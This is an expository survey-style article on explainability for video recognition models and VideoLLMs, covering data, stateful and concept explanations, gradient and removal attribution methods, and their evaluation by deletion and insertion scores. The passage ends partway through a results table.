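# Explaining the decisions of video models: input data, states and middle-level concepts

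## How video models work and what it means to explain one

Explaining the decisions of video models is a branch of explainable artificial intelligence, the study of why trained models return the outputs they do. A video model takes in a sequence of frames and returns the name of an action, an answer to a question or a description in words. It learns to do this from a large set of examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Training adjusts the model's weights, which can number in the billions, until its outputs match the examples. A reader can learn almost nothing from these weights about why the model labelled one recording "opening a door" and another "closing a door". Researchers developed most explanation methods for still images first. Hiley, Preece and Hicks (2019), in *Explainable Deep Learning for Video Recognition Tasks*, found only two methods for drawing a heat map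 over the input that were designed specifically for video.

### From frames to a decision

Video reaches a model as an array of numbers. In the notation of *V-CAST* (2026), a paper on making video models more efficient, the array has the shape T × H × W × 3, for T frames, each H pixels high and W pixels wide, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. Below, a clip means the short sequence of frames that a model receives as one input, which is often much less than the whole recording. The encoder in *V-JEPA 2* (2025), a family of video models from Meta, is first trained on clips of 16 frames at 256 × 256 pixels, so each clip holds a little over three million numbers. Later in training, the clips grow to as many as 64 frames, or about 16 seconds.

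The simplest design runs an image model on each frame and averages the results. Early systems did this, and it often works, but the average is the same whether the frames run forwards or backwards. The four kinds of model relevant here each have some way of taking frame order into account.

A recurrent network processes the frames in sequence. An image network first turns each frame into a list of features. The recurrent part then takes in these lists one at a time and updates an internal state at each step, so the state after frame ten depends on frames one to ten and on their order. The common variant, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), has memory cells that hold information over longer stretches. Hiley and colleagues note that both take a lot of computation to train, because the training signal must travel back through every time step.

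Convolutional networks slide small grids of weights, called kernels, across an image. A kernel responds strongly wherever the pixels under it match its pattern, such as a vertical edge. In a 3D convolutional network, the kernel also extends over several frames, so its pattern can be an edge moving to the left. Later layers combine these responses over larger areas and longer time spans. A two-stream network processes motion separately, with one network taking the frames and a second taking optical flow, an estimate of how far and in which direction each point in the picture moves between frames.

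Video transformers cut the clip into small patches and turn each patch into a vector, or token. In each layer, every token then takes in a weighted sum of other tokens, an operation called attention. The model computes the weights from the tokens themselves. A patch in frame 2 can therefore draw directly on a patch in frame 14. *About Time* (Stergiou and Poppe, 2024), a survey of action understanding, describes many variants, which differ mainly in which tokens may exchange information. The V-JEPA 2 encoder, a current video transformer, learns from video without labels by predicting the features of regions hidden during training.

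A VideoLLM joins a vision encoder to a language model. *V-CAST* describes the standard pipeline. The encoder produces P feature vectors for each of T frames, and a projector, usually a small network, converts them to the size of the language model's word tokens. The resulting T × P visual tokens go into the language model together with the tokens of the question. The model then generates the answer one token at a time, each depending on the video, the question and the tokens already produced. Many systems apply an image encoder to sampled frames and leave temporal modelling to later modules, according to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026). Some newer models supply the time explicitly. *PURA* (2026) describes how Qwen2.5-VL ties the position codes of its tokens to absolute time and how Qwen3-VL adds timestamps as text.

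Research has moved strongly towards this last kind. *Watch, Remember, Reason* (Meng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) traces a shift from short clips and isolated recognition tasks to language-model systems whose inputs may last minutes or hours. The largest group of these systems, 79 of the 127 in a catalogue cited in *Why Is Video Still So Expensive?* (2026), uses an encoder and projector to feed visual tokens to the language model. The encoders are also transformers. Other systems first convert the video to text, such as captions or object tracks, and some do both. Older kinds of model still matter for explanation, since both of the video-only methods that Hiley and colleagues found in 2019 were for 3D convolutional networks.

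### Two tasks and two datasets

Most work on explanation concerns two tasks, action recognition and video question answering. In action recognition, the model scores each label in a fixed list and chooses the one with the highest score. In video question answering, the model receives a clip and a question in ordinary language, and either picks an answer from several options or writes one. This difference matters for explanation because the question determines which part of the clip is relevant. For example, "What colour is the cup?" and "Did she pick up the cup before the phone?" may concern the same five seconds but need quite different explanations.

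Datasets differ just as much in what they require of a model. *UCF101* (Soomro, Zamir and Shah, 2012) contains 13,320 YouTube videos of 101 kinds of action, with an average length of 7.21 seconds. The labels include playing the cello, surfing, sumo wrestling and brushing teeth, and for many of them one frame is enough to identify the action. Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues (2017) criticised existing datasets for this in *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense*. They gave crowd workers templates such as "Dropping something into something" and asked them to film themselves performing the actions for two to six seconds with objects they chose. Since a worker may drop a shoe or a spoon, knowing the object is little help in predicting the label. The second version, Something-Something v2, has 220,847 videos in 174 classes, including pretending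 to open something without opening it.

In *Temporal Relational Reasoning in Videos*, Zhou, Andonian and colleagues (2017) tested how much frame order matters on two datasets. They combined features from eight frames either by plain averaging, which discards order, or with a module that compares ordered pairs, triples and larger groups of frames. On UCF101, averaging was 82.7% correct and the ordered module 83.8%. On the first version of Something-Something, averaging reached 19.5% and the ordered module 34.4%. Part of that gap could come from the module's extra trained weights. For a cleaner comparison, they also trained the ordered network on shuffled frames, which made no difference on UCF101 but greatly reduced accuracy on Something-Something.

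The contrast is one of degree. A network trained on single frames still got 11.4% on the first version of Something-Something, where random guessing among 174 classes would get less than 1%, and shuffling the frames did not lower accuracy on some nearly static classes. *VidConv* (2022) reversed the frames at test time for five later models, including transformers. They lost only a little accuracy on Kinetics, a larger collection of YouTube videos, and clearly more on Something-Something v2. Recent models are much better at predicting order-dependent labels. Zhou and colleagues reached 48.8% on v2 from frames alone, while *MV-JEPA* (2026) reports 73.9%, and 73.7% for the V-JEPA 2 encoder it builds on, with the encoder's weights fixed and only a small classifier trained on top.

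Training data also affects what an explanation is likely to show. *Video Understanding by Design* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents attention maps for one transformer design, trained separately on different datasets, on a video of someone cutting food. After training on Kinetics-600, the maps highlight the ginger, garlic and coriander lying around, while after training on Something-Something v2 they follow the path of the knife. This is a single example, and attention maps are themselves open to question, but it suggests that explanations should be tied to a particular trained model rather than to an architecture in general.

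### Why a clip is harder to explain than a picture

One way to learn whether part of an input mattered is to remove it and see how the output changes. With a photograph of a dog, covering the dog will often show this. Video is harder because, as Stergiou and Poppe point out, inputs typically consist of tens to hundreds of frames that look very similar. Removing one frame of a cello hardly changes the score, because the neighbouring frames still show the cello. A test that removes frames one by one may therefore give every frame an importance near zero, even though the cello determined the label. Removing frames in groups helps, but even 16 frames have 65,536 different subsets. Long videos add the opposite difficulty, since the decisive evidence may appear only briefly among many redundant frames, as Meng and colleagues stress.

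Sometimes the evidence is in the order of the frames rather than in any single frame. Kim, Kim and Choi (2026), in *V-JEPA-LM*, build training questions by playing a clip forwards and backwards. In one pair, the correct answer to what the person is doing is "opening rice cooker" in one direction and "closing rice cooker" in the other. Both versions contain the same frames, so an explanation that lists the most important frames could be identical for both answers and fail to explain either. Heat maps over pixels have a similar problem. Hiley and colleagues observe that when a region in a frame gets a high score, it is difficult to tell whether the cause was how the region looked or how it moved.

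Removal also changes the motion. Suppose a ball moves 10 pixels per frame. Delete one frame and it jumps 20 pixels, as if its speed had doubled for a moment. Fill the gap with a copy of the previous frame and the ball stops, then jumps. A grey frame instead produces a flash. If the model's output changes, the cause may be the missing content or the strange new movement, and the test alone cannot tell which. *Only Time Can Tell* (2019), a study of which actions really need time, meets the same trouble with whole datasets: cutting a video down to one frame throws away appearance along with time, while shuffling puts random temporal information in place of the true kind. (The reversal results above carry this caveat too. Zhou and colleagues partly escape it, because their shuffled network had trained on shuffled frames.)

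VideoLLMs are also harder to explain because most of them take only a sample of the frames. *HAS* (2026) notes that this loses whatever the other frames contain, and that the loss grows with the length of the video. When such a model answers wrongly, the reason may be that the decisive moment was missing from the sampled frames, in which case analysing those frames cannot reveal it.

### What counts as an explanation

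An explanation of a model's decision describes what led the model to return a particular output for a given input, in terms a person can inspect. These terms may be the input data, the states that the scene or the model passes through, or middle-level concepts such as objects and poses. *xAI-CV* (2025), an overview of computer vision, describes a shift across the field from identifying which parts of an image a model relies on to identifying which concepts it uses.

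A local explanation covers a single decision, for example with a heat map over one clip or a list of the training videos that most influenced one answer. A global explanation describes what a model, or some part of it, responds to in general. Hiley and colleagues give an example in which researchers started from noise and generated the input that most strongly activated the class "diving" in a two-stream network. The result for the optical-flow stream resembled ripples in water, and the result for the frame stream suggested people in swimwear. These results show something of what the network has learned about the class, but they do not explain why it labelled one particular video as diving, where the ripples may have been hidden.

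The other distinction is when the explanation is produced. A post-hoc explanation is computed for a model that is already trained, and leaves the model unchanged. It can therefore be applied to models that were not designed to be explained, but it is a separate procedure with its own assumptions. A built-in explanation comes from the design of the model, which forces decisions through parts that a person can inspect. *Causality Model for Semantic Understanding on Videos* (2025) takes the built-in approach to video question answering, with a module that picks out the part of the video critical to the question and is trained to strengthen the link between that part and the answer. The drawback of this approach is that the model has to be built and trained that way from the start.

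An explanation of any kind can be faithful, plausible, both or neither. It is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model used, and plausible to the degree that it convinces people. Hiley and colleagues report that faithful explanations are often noisy and sometimes unreadable. They also cite a warning by the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton that a map which perfectly highlights the salient object may still be unfaithful to the model.

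Kim and colleagues asked a VideoLLM 540 questions about relative speed, each with three possible answers, so guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. The VideoLLM, trained on ordinary captions and questions, was right 33.7% of the time, and in 89% of cases it gave the same answer for a clip and its re-timed version. The researchers also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict the right answer from a model's internal features. The probe was right 86.7% of the time using features from the V-JEPA encoder, and 83.5% of the time using features taken after the projector.

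Suppose this model happens to answer "faster" about a clip that does play faster, and someone explains that the encoder registered the higher speed and the model based its answer on it. That explanation is very probably false. It names the right cue, and the probe seems to support it, but the model's answers hardly depended on the speed information in the encoder. Kim and colleagues then trained a second model with the same encoder, adding questions that can only be answered from a change within the clip, and it answered 92.8% correctly. The same explanation may well be true of that model, but a probe on the encoder alone could not distinguish the two cases.

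## Three kinds of explanation: input data, states and middle-level concepts

Explanations of video models fall into three families according to what they consist of, regardless of how researchers compute them, whom they are for or how they look on a screen. A data explanation consists of pixels, regions or frames of the clip, or of videos from the training set. A stateful explanation is a sequence of states, either of the scene or of the model's computation. A concept explanation consists of middle-level concepts, which are units of meaning between pixels and the final label, such as an object, a pose, a scene type or a pattern of motion.

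The test does not measure faithfulness. Knowing the family only tells a reader what kind of claim there is to check.

### What each family answers

Data explanations identify which input data influenced a model's decision. Most are attributions, which score how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Users usually see the scores as a heat map over the frames or a short list of the highest-scoring frames.

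Other data explanations use the training set. Hiley and colleagues describe influence functions, which estimate how strongly each training sample affected a given decision. The computation is huge for a large dataset, but they consider this the approach that carries over to video most naturally, because the explanation is itself a set of videos that a person can watch in the same way as the input.

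Stateful explanations describe the sequence of states that led to the model's output. The states may belong to the scene, as when a door is closed, then ajar, then open, or to the model, such as what a recurrent network holds in memory after each frame. The explanation is a timeline or a chain of steps, and changing the order changes the explanation, which is not true of a list of important frames.

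Concept explanations show which meaningful parts influenced a decision and how they are related. The output is typically a list of concepts with weights. Some methods add concept relations, such as order in time, position in space, hierarchy or the influence of one concept on another. *Automatic Concept Extraction for Concept Bottleneck-based Video Classification* (2022) criticises earlier work for keeping to simple concepts, since concepts in video may span several frames and vary in how abstract they are.

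### One clip explained three ways

In a clip of 16 frames, a hand pushes a bottle from right to left across a table. A model labels the clip "pushing something from right to left". The clip, the model and all the numbers below are invented.

The data explanation is a heat map with three chosen frames (5, 8 and 12). Scores are highest on the fingers and the lower half of the bottle, lower on the strip of table to the left, and close to zero on the wall behind. A viewer can see at once that the wall scored low, which would be reassuring if all the training videos of this action came from the same kitchen.

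The map does not show why the bottle's pixels scored highly. For still images, *xAI-CV* gives the example of a highlighted region that could stand for "bird beak" or just "bright area". In video the cause may also be movement, and even a viewer who knew this could not tell from the map whether the hand's movement or the bottle's mattered. *TraCE* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a football clip, where a map that highlights a player and the ball is consistent with a decision based on the kick, the ball's path or the static surroundings.

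A stateful explanation of the same decision could be a list of positions and contacts:

| Frames | Hand | Bottle | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | moves left, towards the bottle | still, on the right | no |
| 5–12 | moves left | moves left, from pixel column 200 to 80 | yes |
| 13–16 | moves back to the right | still, on the left | no |

This timeline describes the scene, so it could be entirely correct even if the model had guessed its label from frame 1. A timeline of the model would show, for example, how its confidence in the label changes. Suppose that confidence is 0.10 after frame 4, 0.55 after frame 8 and 0.90 after frame 12, and then stays level. Together, the two timelines suggest that the decision followed the bottle's movement rather than the hand's approach, but they don't prove it, because two things can change together without being connected.

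The concept explanation lists concepts, each with a strength and a weight. The strength is how clearly the concept is present in the clip, and the weight is how much it counts towards the label. Multiplying the two gives the concept's contribution.

| Concept | Strength | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| object moving left | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| hand touching object | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| hand gripping object | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.1 |
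| bottle | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| table top | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The contributions add up to 3.1. If the rival label "pushing something from left to right" has the same weights except for −2.0 on "object moving left", its total is −0.5. That one concept accounts for the whole gap of 3.6, so the list shows what settled the choice between the two labels. It does not show that the contact began before the movement. A bottle that slid by itself until a hand stopped it could produce much the same list. To rule this out, the explanation would need a concept relation specifying that contact starts first and lasts as long as the movement.

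### Hard cases

**Attention maps** can belong to any of the three families, depending on what the weights connect. Most often, researchers add up a video transformer's attention weights and overlay the result on the patches of the clip, which gives a data explanation. If they instead follow the weights layer by layer, from a patch in frame 2 to a token in frame 14 and on to the output, they describe successive states of the model. In a model that attends over concept scores instead of patches, the weights form a concept explanation. *xAI-CV* cites work by Chefer and colleagues, who argued that attention alone can mislead and combined it with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. Their objection concerns the faithfulness of attention maps and doesn't affect which family a map belongs to.

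**A keyframe shown as an example** is harder to classify, because the same picture can be shown for different reasons. *Looking Beyond the Obvious* (2025), a survey of abstract concepts in video, describes a system for recognising emotions in advertisements. The system picks one frame to represent the whole video, then alters regions of that frame to find which ones matter. This is a data explanation, and it can't include motion because it uses a single frame. A training video that influenced the decision is also data.

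In *Hierarchical Explanations for Video Action Recognition*, Gulshad, Long and van Noord (2023) present a model that learns prototypes, or typical reference examples, at three levels, such as rafting, water sports and sports in general. When the evidence for rafting is weak, the explanation can use water sports instead. One way to decide whether a prototype gives a data explanation or a conceptual one is to ask whether another rafting video would have served equally well. If so, the example represents a category, and the explanation is conceptual. If it matters that this particular video shaped the model, it is a data explanation. "Water sports" also doesn't quite fit the definition of a middle-level concept, because it is broader than the label "rafting" and does not lie between the label and the pixels.

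**A pose sequence used as a concept** combines states and concepts. *Disentangled Concepts Speak Louder Than Words* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) extracts short key clips from the training videos, estimates the positions of the body's joints in each frame and groups similar sequences into clusters. Each cluster is one concept, such as a certain twist of the torso in a baseball swing. The paper uses poses instead of words because people recognise such movements easily but struggle to describe them. The explanation of a decision is a weighted list of clusters, objects and scenes, so by the test it is a concept explanation, although each pose entry contains a small sequence of body states.

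For training, each video gets one label per cluster, which records only whether any of the video's key clips fell into that cluster. The labels don't record the order of the clips, so a wind-up followed by a release would get the same labels as a release followed by a wind-up.

Poses would also capture only the hand in the bottle clip, not the bottle. In *TraCE*, a later paper from partly the same team, Lee and colleagues criticise pose concepts for leaving out objects and interactions. They instead cluster the paths of moving points, whatever those points belong to. This includes the bottle's movement, but the clusters may still not separate it from the hand's. Each path is a list of displacements from frame to frame, without a starting position. While the hand is pushing the bottle, both move left at the same speed, so their paths could well end up in the same cluster. Someone would then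 have to go back to the frames to tell them apart.

**A scene graph that changes over time** is both a concept explanation and a stateful explanation. A scene graph represents things as nodes and the relations between them as links, such as *hand – touches – bottle* and *bottle – on – table*. A single graph is a concept explanation that includes the relations between concepts. A series with one graph per moment is also a stateful explanation, because it shows, for example, that the link "touches" appears at frame 5 and disappears at frame 13. Readers need the names to tell what touched what, and the order to tell on which side the bottle started.

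**The written reasoning of a VideoLLM** often mixes all three kinds in one sentence. For example, "The hand touches the bottle, and then the bottle slides left, as frames 5 to 12 show" names objects, puts events in order and cites frames. Each of these claims needs a different check, so it is best to sort such text claim by claim.

It can also be unclear whether a text explanation describes the model's states or the scene's. In the system of *Leveraging Vision-Language Large Models for Interpretable Video Action Recognition with Semantic Tokenization* (2025), a language model returns an action category and an explanation that can cover the actors, the objects and the sequence of sub-actions. The paper's formula treats both as outputs of one function applied to one input, and nothing in it makes the category depend on the explanation. The paper presents the explanation as insight into how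 the model decides, but from the formula alone, it could equally be a correct timeline of the scene that played no part in the choice of category.

### Other ways of sorting

None of the surveys discussed here uses exactly this threefold division, and the field has no agreed taxonomy. In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of surveys, Schwalbe (2021) notes that terminology and approaches vary widely across explainable AI. In *Explainable Human Activity Recognition*, Kundu, Chen and colleagues (2026) review explanations for models that recognise activities mainly from wearable and other sensors. They criticise many earlier reviews for confusing general properties of an explanation, such as whether it is local or global, with the algorithm that produces it, which leads to overlapping or loosely defined categories.

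One of the five dimensions that Kundu and colleagues propose, the representation level, is close to the test used here. It runs from features, such as a sensor channel or a time window, through concepts and structures to generated pictures and motions. It has no separate level for sequences of states, which is a little surprising because the field's data are all time series.

Papers on video tend to classify the methods that compete with their own. In 2025, Lee and colleagues divided existing work on action recognition into feature attribution and concept discovery, which leaves out states. The broader related-work section of *TraCE* covers methods that highlight regions, concepts found in trained models, concept bottlenecks (layers of concept scores through which every prediction must pass), and video-language systems that point to moments or write out their reasoning. This is probably the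 closest match to the three families, although it splits the concept family into post-hoc and built-in concepts.

Hiley and colleagues separate global from local explanations and divide the local ones into white-box methods, which need access to the inside of the model, and black-box methods, which need only its inputs and outputs. The threefold division does not capture this difference in access. A heat map made from gradients and one made by covering up regions both explain a decision through the input data, but a person who can reach a VideoLLM only through a company's web service can make only the second. The framework that Hiley and colleagues propose is a set of recommendations rather than a taxonomy. They recommend designing methods for video from the start, making them light enough to run in near real time, and fitting them to the user's background. The threefold division also leaves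 out computing requirements and audience.

A fuller scheme comes from Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*. They tag each method along four dimensions:

- *intent*: whether the explanation is post-hoc or built in;
- *object*: whether it is local, global or about a group of samples such as a category;
- *presentation*: whether the result is a number, a map of attention, a graph or tree, a semantic unit such as a concept, or an example;
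- *methodology*: whether it rests on association, on intervention, or on counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened with a different input.

The tags overlap by design. ProtoPNet, an image classifier that compares parts of a picture with learned prototypes, appears under both numbers and examples. Presentation is the dimension most like the test used here. Methodology records how strong the evidence is, which the three families do not. For example, "object moving left" might be on the bottle clip's list because the concept tends to occur with the label, or because someone removed the concept and the score fell. A division by terms puts both cases in the same family.

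The scheme has its own gap for video, because none of its dimensions deals with time. Wan and colleagues define a recognition model as a function from one image to one prediction. The bottle's timeline would have to go under graphs and trees, along with explanations that have no time order.

*Towards Explainable and Interpretable Multimodal Large Language Models* (Dang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) sorts research on explaining language models that also take in images, sound or video by data, model, and training and inference. Its "data" category is wider than data explanations, since it includes benchmarks and applications as well as heat maps. The "model" category ranges from tokens and embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens) to neurons, layers and whole architectures, so it includes both concept and stateful explanations. For example, a neuron that responds to leftward movement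 would provide a concept explanation, while an account of what changes from layer to layer would be stateful. Step-by-step written reasoning goes under inference, where Dang and colleagues treat it largely as a way to reduce false statements without retraining.

This division shows where a fault may lie, which matters to anyone repairing it. Suppose the model calls the bottle clip "pushing something from left to right". A concept explanation might show that "object moving left" scored close to zero, but not whether the encoder failed to register the direction, a later layer lost it, or the training videos never required it.

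## Scoring the pixels and regions of a clip

Two main kinds of methods compute attributions for the pixels and regions of a clip. Gradient methods measure how sensitive a label's score is to small changes in a pixel or in a value inside the model. Removal methods hide parts of the clip and measure how the model's confidence changes. *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021) lists more than twenty attribution methods, including several of each kind.

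### Following gradients back from the label

One forward and one backward pass through a network give a gradient for every pixel of every frame. The resulting maps are fast to compute but hard to read, because the high values tend to be scattered like noise and change position from frame to frame. Grad-CAM, a widely used method from image recognition, avoids this by using a late layer of the network, where each value describes a larger region.

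In a 3D convolutional network, that layer consists of many feature maps. Each is a small grid over time, height and width, with high values where some learned feature is present. Grad-CAM first gives each feature map Aₖ a weight, by averaging the gradient of the class score y over all N cells of the map:

wₖ = (1/N) · Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(t, i, j), summed over all t, i and j

It then adds up the weighted maps and keeps only the positive part:

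M(t, i, j) = max(0, Σ wₖ · Aₖ(t, i, j)), summed over all k

Suppose there are two feature maps with weights 0.5 and −0.3. A cell where their values are 4 and 2 gets 2.0 − 0.6 = 1.4. A cell where their values are 1 and 5 gets 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.0, which the method replaces with 0. The method then enlarges the grid M to the size of the clip and overlays it on the frames.

Averaging gradients over time can hide a feature even when the decision depended on when it occurred, a problem that does not arise with photographs. If the feature raises the label's score early in the clip and lowers it equally later, its gradients cancel, its weight is zero and it disappears from the map.

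The grid is also coarse. *SWAG-V*, by Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues, reports a grid of 7 × 7 cells in space and 2 in time for R(2+1)D, a common 3D network. With an input of 16 frames at 112 × 112 pixels, each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels and 8 frames. In the bottle clip from the previous section, the hand touches the bottle at frame 5, halfway through the first cell, so the map cannot separate the approach from the start of the push.

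*Exploring Explainability in Video Action Recognition* (Saha, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) applied Grad-CAM to a video transformer, Video Swin, on clips labelled "playing tennis". In one clip, the map highlighted the moving rackets. In another, it highlighted the court but not the players. The second map may correctly show that the model recognises tennis by the court, or it may be a bad map, and a viewer can't tell which from the map alone.

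*Saliency Tubes* (Stergiou, Kapidis and colleagues, 2019) presents a related method designed for 3D networks. The method replaces the averaged gradients with the weights that connect each feature map to the label in the network's final layer. It drops feature maps whose weight is below a threshold, adds up the rest and enlarges the result. If a network averages each feature map and feeds the averages into one linear layer, the gradient in every cell equals the final-layer weight divided by N, so the two methods weight the maps in the same proportions. This is probably why Hartley and colleagues obtained identical scores for the two methods on R(2+1)D.

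The evidence for Saliency Tubes consists of visual examples. In a clip of someone opening a door, the highlights were first on the moving hand and then on the moving door, and they stayed where the door had been after it left the picture. Stergiou and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the network responds to the area of motion. Stretching a coarse grid over several frames could also make the highlights linger.

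SWAG-V starts from pixel gradients instead and pools them over superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels that look alike. In a video, a superpixel extends over several frames and can follow a moving leg or hand. Its score is the mean of the gradients inside it. The best variant also uses the gradients to form the groups, with the distance between a pixel and the centre of a group given by

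D = √((d_c/w_c)² + (d_s/w_s)² + (d_g/w_g)²)

where d_c, d_s and d_g are the differences in colour, position and gradient. A larger w makes a difference count for less. Hartley and colleagues settled on 20 for colour and 9 for the gradient, and on 120 superpixels per clip. An explanation on R(2+1)D took 0.74 seconds, against 0.15 for Grad-CAM.

### Hiding regions and watching the confidence

Removal methods differ in how they divide the clip, how many regions they hide at once and how they turn the recorded confidences into scores. *REVEX* (Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues, 2024) separates these choices and adapts six removal methods to video. Four of them, including LIME and Kernel-SHAP, divide each clip into about 200 superpixels that extend over time. All six replace hidden regions with a blurred version of the same content.

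Video LIME makes 1,000 altered copies of the clip, each with a random half of the regions hidden. It runs the model on all of them and fits a linear model that predicts the confidence from which regions were visible. The coefficient of each region is its score. Video Kernel-SHAP uses the same regions and the same number of copies, but varies how many regions it hides and weights the copies so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values. The Shapley value of a region is the average change in confidence when the region is added, taken over every order in which the regions could appear. (The same calculation can score whole frames.)

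Video RISE divides the clip into a 4 × 7 × 7 grid of blocks with smoothed edges and hides a random half of them in each of 1,000 copies. A block's score is the model's average confidence over the copies in which that block is visible. The other three methods are simpler. Video LOCO hides one region at a time, Video UP shows one region at a time, and Video SOS moves a single block of blur through the clip in space and time.

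To see how the rules differ, suppose a clip has just two regions, a hand and a bottle. The model's confidence is 0.9 with both visible, 0.8 with only the hand, 0.6 with only the bottle and 0.1 with neither.

| Method | What the score measures | Hand | Bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOCO | confidence lost when only this region is hidden | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| UP | confidence gained when only this region is shown | 0.7 | 0.5 |
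| RISE | average confidence when this region is visible | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| LIME | coefficient in the linear model | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Kernel-SHAP | Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.3 |

LOCO makes the bottle look almost irrelevant because the hand alone is nearly enough for the label. UP gives both regions high scores for the same reason. The Shapley values average over the two situations and add up to 0.8, the full difference between showing everything and showing nothing. LIME gives the same scores here because all four combinations in the table have equal weight. With 200 regions and 1,000 samples, the two methods usually give different scores.

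Regions can also follow the motion in a clip. AOSA, a method by Uchiyama and colleagues that REVEX includes for comparison, extends a flat patch through the clip along the optical flow. Gaya-Morey and colleagues point out that this goes wrong at camera cuts and with objects that enter late. AOSA also gives a patch the same score in every frame, so the result contains no information about time.

The main drawback of removal is that it needs many passes through the model. *Gradient Weighted Superpixels for Interpretability in CNNs* (2019) proposed an early gradient method meant to produce results similar to LIME's in less time. But removal works with any architecture. In principle it extends to a VideoLLM, with the probability of the chosen answer replacing the label's confidence. This is straightforward for multiple-choice questions. With a free-text answer, hiding a region may lower the probability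 of the exact wording even though the model would still give an answer with the same meaning. Each of the 1,000 copies also needs a pass through a much larger model.

### Searching for the best mask

STEP, the method of Li and colleagues, does not sample random combinations. It searches directly for a small part of the clip that is enough to keep the label. The search adjusts a mask m, with a value between 0 and 1 for each position in each frame, where 1 keeps the original pixel and 0 replaces it with a blurred one. With x for the clip, b for its blurred copy and p for the model's confidence in the label, the quantity to maximise has this form:

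p(m·x + (1 − m)·b) − λ₁ · area term − λ₂ · smoothness term

Without the area term, the best mask would usually keep everything. *Disentangling Where and When* (Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli, 2026) describes this term, which sorts the mask values from high to low and compares them with a target that has ones up to the permitted share and zeros after it. For five positions and a budget of two, the target is 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. A mask with sorted values 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 has a mean squared difference of 0.054 from this target.

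The smoothness term slides an ellipsoid window over the mask, covering neighbouring pixels and frames, and applies the same comparison to the smoothed values. This favours connected regions that persist over time. In *Towards Visually Explaining Video Understanding Networks with Perturbation* (2020), an earlier paper on STEP, the version without this term (EP-3D) kept regions that were less consistent, including an unrelated red object in one frame of a clip labelled "cupboard".

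Vasu and colleagues object that the area term penalises a mask for being too small as well as too large. In the example above, if a single position were enough to keep the label, the mask 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 would still have a difference of 0.2 from the target. The size of the region STEP highlights is therefore a poor guide to how much evidence the model needed. Their own method, which has separate masks for appearance and motion, penalises only area above the target, so this mask would not be penalised.

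### Deletion and insertion scores

To compare maps without asking people which one looks right, researchers usually compute deletion and insertion scores. For deletion, they remove pixels in steps, from highest-scored to lowest, and plot the model's confidence against the share of pixels removed. The deletion score is the area under this curve, and lower is better. Suppose the confidence starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 over three equal steps. The average heights of the three segments are 0.65, 0.3 and 0.15, so the area is (0.65 + 0.3 + 0.15)/3, or about 0.37. A map that ranked the pixels badly might give 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, with an area of about 0.63.

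Insertion instead starts from a blank or blurred clip and adds the highest-scored pixels first. A larger area under the curve is better.

The two scores often disagree. Hartley and colleagues computed both on 18,362 clips from Kinetics-400, and included two baselines that ignore the model altogether. One gives the highest scores to the centre of each frame, and the other to a randomly chosen point. The results for R(2+1)D include:

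| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the frame | 0.167 | 0.304 |
| Random point | 0.265 | 0.322 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.035 | 0.287 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.118 | 0.447 |
| Saliency Tubes | 0.118 | 0.447 |
| EP-3D | 0.074 | 0.266 |
| SWAG-V, colour and gradient | 0.111 | 0.381 |

Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network, has by far the best deletion score but does worse than a random point on insertion. Hartley and colleagues' explanation is that deletion rewards picking out individual pixels while insertion rewards connected regions, and they present SWAG-V as the best balance between the two. However, they chose its gradient method, number of superpixels and weights by optimising these same two scores on the same dataset and network, so the comparison favours it.

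Researchers also disagree about which score to trust. Li and colleagues distrust deletion because they argue that removing pixels step by step tends to create adversarial inputs, which are clips that change the model's output for reasons unrelated to their visible content. The result for guided backpropagation fits this argument well, since removing scattered, highly sensitive pixels could change the prediction without removing the action.

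Vasu and colleagues distrust the insertion score because it favours large masks. They built artificial masks in which 90% of the positions came from a gradient ranking and the rest were random, then enlarged them from 5% to 60% of the clip. The insertion score rose from 0.314 to 0.505, while the deletion score only fell from 0.242 to 0.218. On EPIC-Kitchens-55, a set of first-person kitchen videos, STEP kept 66.1% of the pixels and their own method kept 10.3%. STEP had the better insertion score (0.57 against 0.44), and their method had the better deletion score (0.10 against 0.23). The experiment with artificial masks is good evidence that insertion depends on mask size, though treating deletion as the main measure also favours their own method.

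Both criticisms can be right. There is little reason to trust a map that does well on only one of the scores, or that scores no better than highlighting the centre of the frame.

### Ten methods on three networks

REVEX offers a broader comparison of its six methods with Grad-CAM, Saliency Tubes and two versions of AOSA. Gaya-Morey and colleagues took 30 videos each from Kinetics-400, UCF101 and ETRI-Activity3D, a collection of daily activities filmed with fixed cameras. They used three networks, the transformer TimeSformer and the convolutional TANet and TPN, and kept only videos that all three classified correctly. They could not run Grad-CAM or Saliency Tubes on TimeSformer.

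They also tested whether the maps pointed to the person performing the action. For this they used only the 30 UCF101 videos, which come with boxes that people had drawn around the actor. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest point falls inside the box. Intersection over union (IoU) is stricter: it divides the area that the highlighted region shares with the box by the area that the two cover together. These are the results for TPN, leaving out the second version of AOSA:

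| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Pointing game | Average IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video LIME | 0.15 | 0.76 | 33% | 18% |
| Video Kernel-SHAP | 0.18 | 0.69 | 30% | 16% |
| Video RISE | 0.18 | 0.67 | 33% | 16% |
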